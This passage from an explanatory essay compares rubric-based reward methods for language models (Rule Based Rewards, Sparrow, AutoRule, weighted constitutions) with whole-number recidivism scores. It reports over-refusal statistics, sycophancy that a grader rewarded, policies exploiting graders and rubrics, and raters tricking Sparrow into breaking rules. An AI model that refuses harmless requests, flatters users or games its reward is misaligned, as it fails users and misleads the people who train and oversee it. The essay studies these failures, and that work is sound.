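Sentencing has a similar problem, because changing the table for future defendants didn't reduce the sentences of people already in prison. But a judge can take the status points off an old score, look up the new range and shorten the sentence. A developer can't subtract the flattery bonus from the policy like this, because the policy's parameters don't record the bonus's effect separately.

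In other ways the developer's task is easier. A developer who has kept a copy of the original policy can repeat the training, while a court can't give back years that someone has served. Replacing one model also changes the answers for all its users at once, whereas courts had to decide thousands of requests one at a time. The developer can also apply a new item to old training answers if their full text is still on file, while old court reports often lack the facts that a new rule requires.

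The comparison also fails because the mistakes harm different people. A prisoner given too many points is the one who serves the extra time, and can ask a judge to reduce it. A faulty reward harms the people who use the policy trained on it, and a better model doesn't help a parent who has already followed the policy's bad advice.

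## Written items with fitted weights

People can supply a score's items, verdicts and weights, or an algorithm can learn any of the three from data. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards and Carnegie Mellon University's AutoRule method divide this work between people and algorithms in different ways. So do the risk scores that courts and prisons use to predict who will be arrested again.

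| Design | Items | Verdicts | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow (2022) | Written by researchers | Learned from people's labels | Equal |
| Rule Based Rewards (2024) | Written by researchers | AI grader with written instructions | Fitted |
| AutoRule (2025) | Extracted from preferences | AI grader | Equal |
| Fitted risk scores | Picked by an algorithm from a written list | Official records | Fitted whole numbers |

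The three language-model designs also add a learned reward model to the item score, so part of the total still has no items.

### Rule Based Rewards

OpenAI designed this method for safety training, where a model can fail by giving dangerous help or by refusing a harmless request. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) starts from a written policy that sorts requests into categories and gives each category one of three responses: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal for people who talk about harming themselves, or a full answer.

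The researchers then broke the policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, which they call propositions, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's morals. Written rules rank the combinations of propositions. If someone asks for malware, a refusal with a short apology ranks above a refusal with a lecture, which ranks above supplying the malware.

An AI grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. Graders of four sizes, from smallest to largest, agreed with the labels 43.8%, 68%, 75% and 93.6% of the time. The smallest did worse than chance, and the largest was about the size of GPT-4. Policies trained with the smaller graders were about as safe as those trained with larger ones, but refused more harmless requests.

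To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known kinds to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a malware request, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and the malware itself. The written rules already give the order, so nobody has to rank them. The total reward is

R(x, y) = H(x, y) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

where H is a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φᵢ is usually the grader's probability that statement i is true of answer y, and wᵢ is its weight. For every pair of answers with a known order, the algorithm reduces

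loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

Suppose the helpfulness model scores the malware 2.0 and the polite refusal 0.5. Before fitting, the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. The loss reaches zero once the weighted items give the refusal at least 2.5 points more than the malware. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type would have been enough.

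Members of the research team compared the trained policies on 353 prompts without knowing which policy had written which answer:

| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Avoided needless refusals | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is a kind of average that falls sharply if either percentage is low. It weights the two failures equally, but a developer might not. A developer who thinks a percentage point of unsafe answers is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a point of needless refusals would choose the policy trained on human comparisons. That policy was also safer on 790 unsafe requests from real chatbot users, where a separate moderation model flagged 1.0% of its answers, compared with 4.1% for the policy trained with Rule Based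 Rewards.

Some annotators who compared replies about self-harm had favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. With written items, a developer can change the relevant item and refit the weights instead of correcting the comparisons.

The first policy trained on the human data refused every harmless request in the test. Annotators had ranked many refusals of dangerous requests highly but had rarely seen a refusal of a harmless request that they could rank low. Mu and colleagues had to add such refusals to the data by hand before they could make the comparison in the table. More careful data collection might have narrowed the gap further, but a written item penalises any needless refusal the policy produces, even without an earlier example.

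The strongest argument for the method is that it lets developers amend an existing score. Adding the weighted items to a reward model trained on outdated safety data raised a mid-sized policy's F1 score from 87.7 to 94.2, without any need to replace the old comparisons.

Fitting the weights mattered less than one might expect. The researchers also tried equally spaced weights set by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer down to −1 for forbidden content, and then the same weights multiplied by ten:

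| Weights | F1 score | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 93.1 | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 92.9 | 67.5% |
| Fitted | 94.1 | 76.7% |

The differences in F1 score are small enough to be chance, much as Dawes would have predicted. Style depended heavily on the size of the weights, because small weights couldn't outweigh the helpfulness model. Fitting finds a suitable size automatically.

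An auditor can read the items and their weights but not the helpfulness model that supplies the rest of the reward. A policy can still exploit the grader's mistakes. A high enough helpfulness score can also outweigh a broken rule, and the fitted weights prevent this only for answers like the synthetic ones used to fit them. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to tasks such as essay writing, where people can't easily state what makes an answer good.

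### Sparrow's learned verdicts

DeepMind's earlier design relied on people to judge whether a rule had been broken. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for the chatbot Sparrow, such as "Do not offer financial advice". They gave each rater one rule, asked them to trick Sparrow into breaking it, and then asked whether it had. A model trained on these labels estimates the probability that a given rule was broken in a conversation. The reward for reinforcement learning combined the average rule score with a learned preference score and a few programmed checks.

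When people tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of the conversations. The training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected fewer labels for these rules, partly to protect the raters from distressing material. The researchers also suspect that the people choosing between answers for the preference score, many of whom had never worked with the rules, sometimes picked an answer that broke one.

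Asking about specific rules made the verdicts more reliable. On the same conversations, agreement between raters was 0.53 when they judged specific rules and 0.37 when they judged a single general rule against harm, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on the specific rules rated a conversation that broke a rule as riskier than one that didn't 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained only to predict whether any rule had been broken. With half the data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

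Averaging the probabilities lets high values make up for a low one. If a conversation is certain to satisfy 22 rules but has only a 1% chance of satisfying the last, the average is still 0.96. Glaese and colleagues used the average to train Sparrow, but used a stricter measure, the geometric mean, to choose among several finished answers. The geometric mean multiplies the 23 probabilities and takes the 23rd root, which gives 0.82 in this example and would give zero if any probability were zero.

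Sparrow's rules also missed some harms. When people probed for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a harm that no specific rule covered. Other harms appear only across many answers. A chatbot can obey the rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. On one test of gender stereotypes, reinforcement learning raised the bias score from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias.

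This design is easier to audit than a single preference score because its rules are written down, and because humans label the examples, it does not depend on how an AI grader interprets those rules. But the need for human labels makes it harder to amend. Mu and colleagues count more than 14,000 labelled conversations behind Sparrow, compared with 518 labelled answers for their own method.

### Items taken from preferences

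*AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) derives a list of rules from comparisons between answers. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 a sample of 256 comparisons and asked it to explain why the preferred answer was better. The model then extracted rules from its own reasoning and merged duplicates, which cut the list to 1–2% of its original length. During training, a small AI grader checked each answer against every rule, and the researchers added the share of rules met to a learned reward model's score.

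AutoRule trained a model with 8 billion parameters. After adjusting for length, its answers beat GPT-4's 21.6% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the best policy trained without the rules. In a longer run, with two passes through the data, the ordinary policy began to decline after step 52 and the AutoRule policy did not. A run tuned to control length also avoided the decline on familiar prompts, though it did worse on new ones. Each of these checks used only 128 prompts.

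Much of the gain may come from a requirement the researchers wrote themselves. They told the grader to pass an answer only if it met the rule and was concise. Without the conciseness requirement, the win rate was 14.5% or 16.5%, depending on how they scaled the rule score, so the extracted rules alone did no better than the best policy without rules.

The grader was also somewhat inconsistent. When Wang and Xiong repeated each check 100 times with some randomness, the more common verdict came up about 83% of the time on average. They removed the randomness for training, which makes the verdicts repeatable but doesn't ensure they are correct.

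The extracted list helps auditors see what the comparisons seem to reward, and developers can edit it. But it can also turn the annotators' bad habits into official rules. If annotators favour answers that give US hotline numbers, a model asked to justify their choices may well write a rule that says to give them.

*Auto-Rubric* (2025) replaces the learned reward model with a written rubric. It searches for a rubric that lets an AI judge reproduce people's choices, so everything learned is in words that a person can read and edit. The judge still decides how to combine the rubric's items.

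Another approach is to learn which items to use. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, trained a selector to choose five safety rules from a pool of 100 for each pair of answers. The selector favours relevant rules on which the answers differ most. The five scores count equally in deciding which answer is better, and an ordinary reward model is then trained on these decisions. In January 2025 that model had the highest safety score on the RewardBench leaderboard, ahead of more than 160 others.

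Choosing the items on which two replies differ doesn't determine how much each item should count. With equal weights, reply A about ear pain would still score higher than reply B, even though A leaves out the warning signs. Developers can edit the pool of rules, but they then have to relabel the pairs and retrain the reward model, which doesn't break its scores down by item.

### What a weight does

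When a grader outputs a confidence score instead of a yes or no, an item's weight both reflects how much the item matters and corrects for how much it changes the grader's score. Suppose that naming the warning signs raises the score by 20 on average, while using plain words raises it by 5. With equal weights, naming the warning signs counts four times as much as using plain words, even though nobody chose that ratio.

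Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tried to remove this imbalance by using the correct verdicts to rescale every item so that meeting it added the same amount on average. With a small grader, the share of prompts with all answers ranked correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. One reason is that magnifying a weak signal also magnifies its noise.

They also compared equal weights, the benchmark's own importance weights, and weights learned by a small network, as in Rule Based Rewards. Across ten combinations of grader and scoring method, learned weights improved the ranking in nine, by 0.4 to 5.2 percentage points. The importance weights improved it in four and worsened it in four. But the test defines the correct ranking by the number of items met, so it can't show whether weighting by importance produces better answers. The learned weights need labelled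 data and can overfit it.

A simpler fix is to cap the grader's extreme scores so that one very confident score can't determine the ranking. With equal weights and the small grader, capping raised the share of correct rankings on new prompts from 75.8% to 80.2%. With a stronger grader, it made almost no difference. Fan and colleagues then trained a policy on writing tasks three times with each reward. On a scale from 10 to 100, the untrained model scored 43.3, the policies trained on raw scores averaged 45.8, and those trained on capped scores averaged 52.2.

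How best to treat a grader's confidence is unsettled. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) objects that when items have equal weights and verdicts are recorded without confidence, a doubtful verdict counts as much as a certain one. Including confidence in the score addresses that objection, but the grader's certainty then acts as a weight that nobody wrote down.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has an AI model compare the importance of items two at a time and derives weights from its choices. These weights predicted people's preferences up to 5.79% better than equal weights did. The number of comparisons grows from 45 for ten items to 435 for thirty. The paper warns that in fields such as healthcare the model may be unable to identify which items matter most, and the weights in the ear-pain table depend on that judgment.

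### A constitution with weights

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious recent successor to Rule Based Rewards and covers a model's general conduct. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 items, and used the 89 relevant to their experiments. Three open models each scored answers on these items and ranked the same answers using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted weights for the items that reproduced each model's rankings. Unlike the three earlier designs, this one adds no separate reward model.

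Google's Gemma 3 had ranked answers in a way that gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see this weight and change it. Policies trained with a strong penalty on sycophancy were much less likely to rate a text higher because the user liked it, even for kinds of text left out of training.

Sycophancy is hard to judge from one answer, because the model might have given the same answer without knowing the user's opinion. The grader compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the substance changes. The researchers can detect discrimination in the same way, by changing a person's apparent gender and leaving everything else the same. These comparisons can catch some biases that Sparrow's rules would miss because they are applied to one conversation at a time.

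A short list of items can also keep a bias out of the score. The researchers altered comparisons of job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias and applied it to film recommendations too. Policies trained with the weighted items changed little, because the list has an item for treating people differently but no item that records which gender benefits. The same restriction would stop the score from learning something useful that nobody had listed, such as what the Atari agents learned about oxygen.

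Changing one weight sometimes changed more than one kind of conduct. Raising the weight on helpfulness produced more helpful answers but also more harmful ones, and it made some models more politically liberal. The design is clearly better for auditors and for developers who want to amend a score, but it is unknown whether it is harder to game. Gaebler and colleagues picked the best answers from a fixed set and trained models to imitate them. They did not run reinforcement learning against the score, which is where policies have exploited other rubrics.

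### Risk scores with small whole numbers

Criminal justice has used prediction tables since the 1920s. Designers often fit a statistical model to past cases and round its weights. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, instead had an algorithm search directly for whole numbers from −10 to 10 that made the fewest mistakes, using at most eight items. They had records of 33,796 people released from American prisons in 1994 and 48 yes-or-no facts about each, with race left out. This is the table for predicting any arrest within three years:

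| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 2 |
| At least five earlier arrests | 2 |
| An earlier arrest for a misdemeanour | 1 |
| No earlier arrests | −1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The table predicts an arrest if the total is above 1. It therefore predicts one for a 39-year-old with six earlier arrests, none for a misdemeanour, who scores 2, but not for the same person at 40, who scores 1.

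The researchers compared their tables with eight other methods, some of which combine hundreds of decision trees. The measure is the chance of ranking a person who was arrested above one who wasn't, so guessing would score 0.50:

| Arrest for | Share arrested | Whole-number table | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Drugs | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
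| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Murder or manslaughter | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.70 |

For most outcomes, a point table that someone can add up by hand was almost as accurate as the more complex methods. The exception was the rarest crime, for which even the more complex methods were not very accurate.

A table that loses only a little accuracy may still not be good enough to decide anyone's future. The five-line table flagged 76.6% of the people who were arrested again, but also 44.5% of those who weren't. About 71% of the people it flagged were arrested again, compared with 59% of everyone released. Only about one in 90 of those flagged by the table for murder or manslaughter was arrested for either crime. The records also lacked basic facts about education, jobs and family.

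The main strength of these tables is that they are easy to audit. A prisoner can check each fact, redo the sum and see which line made the difference, which Eric Loomis couldn't do with COMPAS. Prisoners also can't easily game items such as age and past arrests, though police decisions affect who has an arrest record. Amending a table is slow, because fitting new points to a three-year outcome means waiting three years for the data.

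Fitted points can also reward the wrong conduct. In the domestic violence table, a record of misconduct in prison subtracts five points, the largest value on the list. Only about 1% of people with such a record were later arrested for domestic violence, compared with 3.5% overall, perhaps because states differed in what they recorded. The deduction may improve predictions about people already released, but a prisoner who read the table could lower their score by breaking prison rules. Zeng and colleagues' method lets designers set in advance whether an item may add or subtract points, and Gaebler and colleagues tested the same safeguard on their constitution.
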